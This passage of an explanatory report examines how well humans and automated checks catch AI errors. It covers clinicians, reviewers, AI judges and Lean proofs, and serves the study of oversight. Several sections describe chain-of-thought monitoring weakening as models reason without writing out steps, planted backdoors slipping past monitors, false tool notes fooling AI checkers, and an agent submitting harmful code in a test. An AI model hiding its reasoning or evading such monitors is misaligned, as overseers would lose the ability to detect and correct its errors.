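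That is plausible, but physicians who were right only 11.5% of the time had little accuracy to lose. A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on cases the AI also got right. More students than physicians were deferential.

However, that measure of deference partly reflects diagnostic ability. On average, participants saw two or three cases that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a three in four chance of getting all of those cases wrong and so being counted as deferential. The students may have looked more deferential partly because they knew less about skin disease.

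Written explanations did not clearly help the physicians. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with explanations and 25.8 points with the answer alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But physicians who saw explanations were better at judging when their own answers were right, which would help a clinic that sends doubtful cases to a specialist. Specialists may also gain a little from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's answers alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, although 20 of them did worse with explanations.

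### When the model is better than its reviewer

A reviewer's expertise is a weaker safeguard once the model is better at the task than the reviewer. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, human readers compared for skin lesion diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which a model classified skin lesions better than readers with less than three years' experience, but worse than experts with more than ten. The experts could probably improve on that model's answers, while the newer readers might make them worse.

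Consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time. Its reviewer is right 80% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. Out of 1,000 questions:

- both are right on 0.95 × 0.80, or 760
- only the model is right on 0.95 × 0.20, or 190
- only the reviewer is right on 0.05 × 0.80, or 40
- both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.20, or 10

The reviewer and the model disagree on 230 questions, and the model is right on 190 of them, about 83%. A reviewer who knows this should defer to the model, which leaves 50 errors, because insisting on their own answer each time would leave 200. But deferring removes none of the model's errors. The reviewer had the right answer to 40 of the 50 questions the model got wrong, but could not tell them from the 190 on which the reviewer was wrong.

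The reviewer here has worked out an answer independently, weighed it correctly against the model's and deferred for a good reason. This differs from automation bias, in which a reviewer defers when they could have recognised the error. More effort would help only if it made the reviewer's own answers more accurate.

As the model improves, the reviewer keeps disagreeing with it at least 200 times in 1,000, but is hardly ever right:

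| Model's accuracy | Disagreements | Model right | Reviewer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| 90% | 260 | 180 | 80 |
| 95% | 230 | 190 | 40 |
| 99% | 206 | 198 | 8 |

A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still help if they know which questions they are good at. If the model is 95% accurate, they should overrule it only when their own evidence makes them more than 95% sure. Suppose the model makes 50 errors on 1,000 questions, and the reviewer is 99% accurate on 300 of the questions and about 72% accurate on the rest, or 80% overall. If the model is equally accurate on both groups and the reviewer overrules it only on those 300, they fix about 15 of its errors and add about 3, which leaves 38.

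Reviewers may not know their own strengths that well. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people were confident in most of the code whose defects they had missed. It is also optimistic to assume that reviewers and models make mistakes independently. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. At that correlation, the reviewer in the example would disagree with the model on only about 4 of its 50 errors, and the model would be right in 97% of all disagreements.

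Even a leading specialist's answer can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them for an average of less than $3 each.

The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case.

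A reviewer who trusted the experts' solutions would have replaced correct results with wrong ones. The disagreements were still useful because they led people to look again. But reworking a calculation can take a specialist most of a day, and no physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct, and there would have been no disagreement to investigate.

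The stronger models' mistakes were also harder to see. Some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert, such as when two of them used formulas for five dimensions on a problem set in four. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler errors, such as taking the starting conditions from a relevant paper instead of from the question. This could happen even if no developer rewarded a model for looking right, because the mistakes that are easiest to see may also be the easiest for a better model to avoid.

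A physicist who can't check a calculation may still notice that it answers the wrong question. Chandra and colleagues say that human experts are still needed to choose problems, because agents asked to suggest new ones tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They base this on experience and conversations, not measurements.

### Reading the model's reasoning

A reviewer who can't judge an answer might try to judge how the model reached it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reviewer can look for a false assumption or a missing step. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model got its answer.

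The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

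Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out the steps. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that this ability grows as models get better at predicting text. Later stages of training can also give models more control over what their written reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but they expect written reasoning to become a weaker guide as models become more intelligent.

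Whether a reviewer needs the written reasoning to show how the model reached its answer depends on what the reviewer is checking. A mathematician can check a written proof line by line, and a valid proof establishes the result even if the model found it in some other way. But a manager who wants to know whether a model marked down older job applicants needs the reasoning to show how the model actually ranked them. If the model can rank applicants without writing anything down, reasoning that never mentions age is only weak evidence that age didn't affect the ranking.

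Reviewers can sometimes see that a model's output is harmful without knowing how the model produced it. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes how a human reviewer stopped harmful code that an AI agent had submitted to an open-source project in July 2026, during a test by AISI. The defects in code are in the text under review, so a reader who knows enough has a chance of finding them. But a ranking of job applicants is only a list of names, and a manager would have to read the applications to find out what was wrong with it.

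## Ways to make reviewers catch more

Reviewers miss many errors they could have recognised, because they follow the model's answer, stop looking too soon or have too much to read. Hospitals and firms can do something about each of these causes, but better procedures won't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing is meant to stop people accepting an answer without working on the problem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hurried judgements.

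Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on AI advice with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time and gave reasons for its suggestions. Some participants saw its advice immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient:

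| Group | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

The three forcing procedures worked about equally well. They more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people without AI were still nearly twice as accurate on those meals.

Forcing did not clearly improve accuracy overall. The AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals. On the others, the figures suggest that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67%. By the same rough estimate, forcing helps only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

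People also found the forcing procedures more complex, and they tended to resist wrong advice best when using the designs they liked and trusted least. If a clinic let its staff choose a design, they would probably choose one without forcing.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters when physicians see a model's diagnoses. Seventy physicians in the United States each had an hour for up to six written cases, with help from a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's diagnoses first, while the other wrote down their own answers, then saw the model's and could revise. The system was meant to compare its reasoning with the physician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

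Physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the model's answers and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the model's answers first scored 85%, and the model alone scored 87%. The difference between the two groups' scores of 82% and 85% could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the model's answers first did clearly better, by 8.9 percentage points. Answering first also took longer, about 12 minutes a case compared with 10.5 among physicians who followed the instructions.

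Having physicians answer first influenced the model too, because they pasted their answers in along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the model went first. The physician's answers sometimes influenced the model even though it had instructions to disregard them. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the model write its answer before it receives the physician's.

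Answering first did not help in the GPT-4 trial or in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, but probably for different reasons. In the trial, GPT-4 was usually right, so physicians did better the more they followed it. The trial planted no errors, so it is weak evidence on whether answering first helps people catch a model's mistakes. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI ended up always wrong, and some participants still gave up correct answers.

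Reviewers who answer first have a judgement of their own, but they still have to decide whether to trust it over the AI's. In the meal task, anyone who looked carefully could see the starchy food the AI had missed. The heart-sound AI only classified sounds as normal or abnormal, so listeners who disagreed had nothing specific to check. Making reviewers answer first therefore seems most useful when they haven't looked carefully and the error is obvious once they do.

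A result cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026) fits this explanation. Three forcing procedures did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, a forecast that nobody can check by looking more closely.

### Planting known errors

Planted errors are a remedy for the low-prevalence effect. At many airports, threat image projection software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners therefore see threats more often and get frequent feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are so rare.

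*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested whether planting targets makes people better at finding real ones. In one of its experiments, 81 people looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Planting targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no clear rise in false alarms. People took about 5% longer to correctly report that no target was present.

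Most of the gain was for the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets, where people's success rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Success with the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. A clinic that planted only wrong doses might therefore make reviewers better at finding wrong doses but not at noticing missing questions.

Planting targets helped even when nobody told participants what they had missed, which suggests that it worked by making targets seem more common. The researchers still recommend feedback, because a planted target can't change people's expectations if they never notice it.

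Airports that adopted threat image projection detected more threats than those that had not, according to a study the same paper cites. But the data on screeners' performance are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much the planted images help.

There is much less evidence on language models. Researchers have often planted errors in model output, as Biro and colleagues did with patient messages, but they did so to measure reviewers' performance, not to improve it. The closest sign of a benefit comes from Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, in which programmers caught more silent defects after they saw their first results. The same method might work for letters and code, but reading for sense is very different from looking for a T.

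*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as code changes with hidden backdoors, throughout the work of AI companies' agents. Companies would report the share that neither AI monitors nor people caught. A flaw that got past the monitors would count as a miss even if no person ever saw it, which matters because less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The paper cites medical testing as a precedent, since US laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples.

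Planting errors in live work is also dangerous. If a reviewer misses a planted wrong dose, the software has to remove it before the letter goes out.

### Sending people only some of the work

Overloaded reviewers may catch more errors if they see fewer items. An organisation can choose which items to send them based on what is at stake, such as every payment above a certain amount, or on how uncertain the model is.

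Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and marks 200 as uncertain, including 35 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors they read would catch 21 by reading those 200, compared with 30 by reading all 1,000. If the time saved let the reviewer work more carefully and catch 80%, they would catch 28. But even a perfect reviewer who read only those 200 would miss the 15 errors that the model had not marked as uncertain.

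If an update made the model confident about 40 of its 50 errors, a perfect reviewer who saw only the outputs it marked as uncertain could catch only ten. The reviewer's catch rate on those outputs would still be 100%, so it would not reveal the problem. To find confident errors, the organisation has to check a random sample of the unmarked outputs. If 800 unmarked outputs contained 15 errors, a sample of 50 would miss all of them about 38% of the time. A sample of about 145 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

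People also react to being told that a model is unsure. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, in written cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three. An AI estimated the likelihood of each. For one group, the system hid its wrong estimates and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions that the AI got wrong or that the system would have hidden:

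| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's estimate | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong estimates prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing estimate as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though each had ticked a box confirming that it was not. Missed treatments rose by about 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that practice might help.

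Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to decide which estimates to hide, so that group never saw a wrong one. A real system would hide only its low-confidence estimates. Clinicians would still see its high-confidence errors, and wrong estimates did the most damage when they were shown.

### Choosing who reviews

Some people are much better reviewers than others. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes research by Dobolyi and colleagues on facial recognition systems, where software suggests a match and a person reviews it before anyone acts. The researchers gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test. The highest scorers tended to agree most with the algorithms about which faces looked alike. Dobolyi told the university that organisations need to measure how well a person does the task, just as they would with an AI model.

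The study measured agreement, not how often people caught an algorithm's mistakes. A reviewer whose judgments of faces always matched the algorithm's would approve all its errors. An organisation should therefore test potential reviewers on outputs that its own system got wrong, as well as on general ability.

The test also needs correct outputs, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a standard measure of how well people tell the two apart:

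*d′* = *z*(share of errors flagged) − *z*(share of correct outputs flagged)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose Ana flags 80% of errors and 20% of correct outputs, while Ben flags 60% of errors and 5% of correct outputs. Ana's *d′* is 1.68 and Ben's is 1.90. Ben is better at telling correct outputs from errors, but Ana catches more errors because she objects more readily. Ben could probably catch more than Ana if he objected as readily as she does.

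Such tests have to be large. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 correct cases give *d′* a standard error of about 0.25 in their example, so a test that size could not reliably tell Ana and Ben apart. At five minutes a case, it would take each of them almost 17 hours. Relying on naturally occurring errors would take far longer. In Jarmak's example, 100 ordinary items contain only two defects, so one miss changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

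Using only the best reviewers also leaves fewer people to do the work. Giving the best reviewers the riskiest items may be a better use of their skill.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

Linking each statement in a summary to the passage that supports it can cut checking from minutes to seconds. Links work well against invented facts if the reviewer opens them and the passages really support the statements. They don't help with omissions, because a missing statement has no link. To catch those, the software would have to list important passages in the source that the summary leaves out.

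Explanations are riskier because they can make people more likely to accept wrong answers, as GPT-4V's did when lay people judged photographs of skin. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians also deferred particularly strongly to a language model when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. *AI Watchdog* cites a more promising design, in which software split a data analysis into smaller goals and assumptions that users could edit. This made the work easier to verify and correct because users could check each step.

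General warnings that the AI can err don't seem to be enough on their own. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their mix of dark and light cells. On images where the AI's advice was wrong, people made errors 32% of the time with a warning and 35% without one, compared with 4% for people who had no AI. The warning seemed to help more in a later phase, when the error rates on such images were 15% with a warning and 24% without one.

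A warning about a particular answer may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on the average rating by three different language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half.

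That is one of the more encouraging results for any remedy, though the range of uncertainty runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The physicians received both cues together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The traffic light may also do worse on a model's natural errors, because different models often make the same mistakes, whereas nothing would lead other models to share the errors the researchers planted.

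Highlighting doubtful passages has a similar weakness, because reviewers may stop reading the rest. An organisation can test for this by planting errors in unhighlighted passages, as researchers did in an experiment described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*.

### Second readers, rotation and daily limits

A second reader can catch errors the first missed through inattention, but helps less when both find the same errors hard to spot. The evidence is mixed for rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. The second reader should record a judgement before seeing the first reader's, so as not to be swayed by it.

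Rotating people between reviewing and doing the work unaided is meant to preserve their skill. Some regulators already require practice. In the United States, licensed nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep their licenses active. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they return. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for reviewers, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum.

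Their simulation shows why an organisation might neglect staff practice. With the weakest automated checker, staff and checker together caught 86.8% of errors, and staff caught 75.0% when the checker first failed. With the strongest, they caught 99.3% together, but staff caught only 21.5% when the checker first failed, because the organisation had found it cheaper to let practice lapse. These figures come from a model's assumptions, not from real staff, but the temptation to save money this way is real.

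Daily limits on review work help with tiredness and hurry. The right limit depends on the work, and an organisation can look for it by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch at different points in a shift. A limit means hiring more reviewers or producing less. It can't fix a check that is weak from the start, as the approval of coding agents' commands was in Anthropic's experiment.

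### A protocol for discharge summaries

Suppose a hospital has a model draft 1,000 discharge summaries a month. A discharge summary tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital, which medicines changed and what still needs doing. The hospital could combine several of the remedies, with numbers chosen here only for illustration:

1. Before opening the draft, the doctor who treated the patient notes the main diagnosis, every medicine started or stopped, and any test result still to come. At one minute each, this takes about 17 hours a month across the hospital.
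2. The draft appears beside the doctor's notes. Each statement links to the patient's record, and the software lists medicine changes and awaited results that the draft leaves out.
3. If the patient has started a blood thinner or is waiting for a result that could reveal cancer, a second doctor makes the same notes independently, however confident the model is.
4. The software plants 20 serious errors a month, half of them false statements and half omissions. When the doctor signs, it shows them the planted error and corrects it if they missed it. Staff know that this happens, but not in which drafts.
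5. Each doctor writes one summary in 20 without a draft.

After three months, the doctors have been shown 60 planted errors. If they caught 42, their measured catch rate is 70%, and the true rate is likely between roughly 57% and 81%. That estimate covers only the kinds of error the hospital planted, and natural errors may be harder to spot.

The hospital therefore also keeps the original drafts. Every month, two doctors who had no part in the review compare 100 randomly chosen drafts and their signed versions with the patients' records, leaving out those with planted errors. At 15 minutes per summary for each doctor, this takes 50 hours a month. After three months, the results might look like this:

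| | Number of drafts | Correct when signed | Wrong when signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft was wrong | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Draft was correct | 270 | 266 | 4 |

The catch rate for natural errors is 50% (range about 31% to 69%), and the false-correction rate is about 1.5% (range 0.4% to 3.8%). Review has cut the share of wrong summaries from 10% to 6.3%. Both ranges are wide, and the auditing doctors will have missed some errors too. If reviewers keep catching a much larger share of planted errors than natural ones, the planted errors are too easy, and the hospital should replace them with copies of errors the audit found.

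The hospital should decide in advance what results would make it stop relying on review. Suppose it will let the model draft only if doctors catch at least 70% of serious errors. For the hospital to be 95% confident of that, doctors would have to catch at least 49 of the 60 planted errors, and natural errors would have to be no harder to catch than planted ones. If doctors caught only 42, the true rate could be well below 70%, and the hospital could have them write the sections on medicines and follow-up themselves and leave the model to draft the rest. Waiting for proof that review had failed would leave patients depending on a weak check for months.

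Review can also stop being useful when the model improves. At the rates found in the audit, doctors add as many errors as they fix when the model gets about 2.9% of drafts wrong. If a new model got only 1% wrong, they would fix five errors in 1,000 summaries and add about 15. Unless the errors they fixed were much more harmful than the ones they added, the hospital would do better to review only the high-risk patients' summaries. It would still need the random audit, because the next update could make the model worse.

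## Checking with AI assistants, tests and formal proofs

The hospital could also automate part of the checking. A second model could compare each discharge summary with the patient's record, and a simple program could check that every dose is within a safe range. Doctors would then have less to look for, but they would improve the result only by catching errors that the automated checks missed.

### What people add to a model

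Shi and colleagues, who measured how far people's errors overlap with a model's, also tested whether people and a model do better together than either does alone. They put 3,957 questions to 416 people from an online panel. Some questions asked whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying, and others were factual. Nine people answered each question, three without help and three with each of two kinds of AI help, which gave 35,613 judgements. Within each group of three, the most common answer counted as the people's answer.

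Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and the model, Anthropic's Sonnet, was right on 65.3%. They were often right on different questions:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

On 12.7% of questions, the people's answer would correct the model's, which Shi and colleagues call the opportunity. On 15.5%, it would replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which they call the risk. Someone who always picked the right answer when either side had it would score 78.0%, the model's 65.3% plus the 12.7%.

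No one has a perfect way to choose between people's answers and the model's. If people's answers always replaced the model's, the catch rate would be about 37% (12.7 out of 34.7) and the false-correction rate about 24% (15.5 out of 65.3), so accuracy would fall. The researchers tried rules based on how confident each side was, in 260 variations. Even with the best-scoring rule for each variation, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sides alone.

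The opportunity was large partly because the researchers chose hard tasks, on which a model had scored below 70% in a first screening. The opportunity can never exceed the model's error rate, so people could add at most two percentage points to a model that was 98% accurate.

AI help did not make people better at finding the model's errors in either of two arrangements. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, with short reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

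| Kind of help | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Question split into parts | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people's gains on questions where they weren't needed were offset by losses on questions where they were. With three possible answers, the opportunity shrank from 12.7% to about 7%, and a perfect chooser's best possible score fell from 78.0% to about 72%. People also recognised fewer dangerous plans with help (81.2%) than without it (89.7%).

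Shi and colleagues call this comparison observational. They collected the data for each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The fall is large, though, and it appeared with both kinds of help. It is also consistent with the randomised trial in which wrong recommendations from ChatGPT lowered physicians' scores.

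It is less clear why people followed Sonnet's mistakes, since they couldn't see which of the three answers it preferred. In the questions about lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The wrong answers may have come with better arguments, or the questions Sonnet got wrong may have been hard for people too. Shi and colleagues cite a more promising approach by Jain and colleagues, who found that people relied on AI more sensibly when it showed them search results and evidence without its verdict.

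### AI critics and judges

An AI critic reads an output, preferably with its sources, and lists possible problems for a person to consider. An AI judge reads the same material and gives a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", which software can act on without a person. According to Shi and colleagues, people did better with help from CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI described in 2024, but person and critic together did not outperform the model alone.

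In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested what LLM judges miss by planting errors in the work of AI agents that look up test results and order drugs in a simulated hospital record system. From 193 correct runs, Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high or an order placed without the required blood test. Six freely available models then judged every run. Each model's score was the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of the matching correct runs it flagged, so a model that flagged everything would score zero.

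Judges that saw only the agent's final answer scored about zero, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Many of the errors left the final answer unchanged, so those judges had no evidence of them. Judges that saw the full record of what the agent did and what the system returned scored 0.75 on average. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value.

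Ghafouri also wrote a conventional program that checked each run against fixed rules, and it missed different errors from the judges:

| Planted error | Number | Caught by fixed rules | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required test skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
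| All eight kinds | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97% of the planted errors, but each run contained only one. Ghafouri had chosen correct runs that already passed the rules, so the experiment can't show how often the rules would raise false alarms.

Adding more judges helped much less than adding the rules. The best judge scored 0.81 and all six together about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors. On average, each judge caught 84% of the faulty runs. If the judges had missed errors independently, a majority of at least four would have flagged about 94% of those runs, but the actual figure was 87%. For misreported values, voting lowered the catch rate from 49% for the average judge to 35% for the majority, since a vote strengthens whichever view is more common. Shi and colleagues found a similar limit. Choosing perfectly between Sonnet and Gemini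 would have scored 74.9% on their test questions, compared with 78% to 79% for choosing perfectly between people and either model.

AI judges can also identify an error and still approve the output. In a sample of 40 runs that judges wrongly called safe, nine of the explanations included the fact that the reported value contradicted the patient's record. A person who reads the explanation might catch such a case, but not if the software shows only the verdict.

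If one run in a hundred were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be real. A doctor who checked only the flagged runs would therefore find an error in one of every four, rather than one in a hundred, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. The doctor would still miss any errors the judge hadn't flagged.

### When one machine reassures another

Firms often give an AI judge the results of other tools, and the judge may rely on them too much. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied models that look for security flaws in code using notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The study used 916 pairs of functions, each with a flawed version and its repaired version. For some, the researchers replaced true notes with false ones that a careful reader of the code could have refuted.

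One model found 64% of the flaws when notes falsely stated that the code contained a safety check, compared with 75% when the notes about the same code were true. In a later test of seven other models, false assurances of this kind lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of them. False alarms did no such harm. When a note wrongly stated that a repaired function lacked a check, the first model's accuracy rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the check and found it.

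Some models were hardly affected by false assurances, but they tended to flag almost everything anyway. The general pattern still resembles the omission errors of people in simulated cockpits, who missed problems that their automated aid had not flagged. Checkers have less reason to keep looking after an all-clear than after an alarm, which gives them something to look for.

Telling the models to treat assurances as unproven claims seemed to help at first, but the benefit disappeared on new code. Having a model check each note separately before the audit worked better. On 300 new pairs, one model's accuracy when given false assurances rose by 12 points. Another model's rose by about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

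### Tests and formal proofs

A test can be misleading if it checks the wrong things. The automatic grader that came with Ghafouri's set of tasks caught 91% of the planted errors, more than the judges did, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required blood test. It checked answers and orders, which were correct in those runs.

A formal proof can cover every case. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a popular program for checking proofs this way. A person or a model writes both the statement and its proof in Lean's language, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows. Readers only have to check that the formal statement expresses what they meant, without having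 to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

It can be hard to check that a formal statement covers everything the program should do. Suppose a firm asks a model for a program that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, so the proof checker Lean would accept the proof. The firm must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Checking these two short conditions is much quicker than reading the program, but a reviewer who doesn't notice that the second is missing could approve a useless program with a valid proof.

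Such mismatches occur in practice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, fewer than half of them with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code. But according to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on social media, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is one of the paper's lesser results. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed that it did.

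Definitions can mislead too. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote small Lean files that appear to prove absurdities such as 2 + 2 = 5. Three of them passed every automated check of the proof, and only someone who read the definitions would have seen the problem.

### A proof that people also understood

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is an example of how people and a proof checker can divide the work. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. An input's influence is the average, over all settings of the inputs, of the squared change in the polynomial's value when that input flips. The conjecture is that if the polynomial has degree *d* and variance *v*, some input has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, regardless of the number of inputs. If this is true, then for most random data, a quantum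 computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and that Lean accepted it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons to believe the proof: Lean certified it, and experts had gone through it and understood it. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof himself and no longer claimed to be an expert on the problem.

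The certificate was enough to establish that the formal statement was true. The experts could explain why it was true, and researchers at Stanford and MIT soon wrote an exposition for others. People also had to correct misreadings of the result. A computer science professor told a large online audience that it had ended hopes of quantum supremacy, the ability of quantum computers to do things ordinary ones can't. Aaronson replied that it rules out only one kind of advantage, which most researchers already doubted. Lean could not have caught the professor's mistake, because it was in the English description of the result, not the proof.

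Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models that same month to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which one person reading ten lines a minute would need about 14 working years to finish. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

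*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that experts had already carefully vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics for Lean. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. This is an attractive way for conferences facing a surge of AI-written papers to check correctness, but it doesn't establish whether a result is worth publishing.

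### Work that has no formal statement

Most of what language models write has no exact definition of correctness to prove it against. To prove that a discharge summary was right, a hospital would first have to define "right" in exact terms. It could do this for a rule such as "every medicine on the discharge list appears in the summary at the same dose", but not for "the summary mentions everything the family doctor needs to know", because what the doctor needs to know depends on the patient, and two good doctors may disagree about it.

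Legal work has the same problem. A program can check that a contract defines every term it uses, but whether 14 days is "reasonable notice" depends on how a court would see the circumstances. Hardly anything that matters in a letter to a grieving family could be stated formally.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. If a nurse enters the wrong potassium level, a program can prove that the dose follows the hospital's rule for that level, and the dose will still be wrong for the patient.

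Even programmers prove very little of what they write. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes an ordinary web app written entirely in Lean. Official test suites define what the app has to do, and Leangineering proved only a few of its properties.

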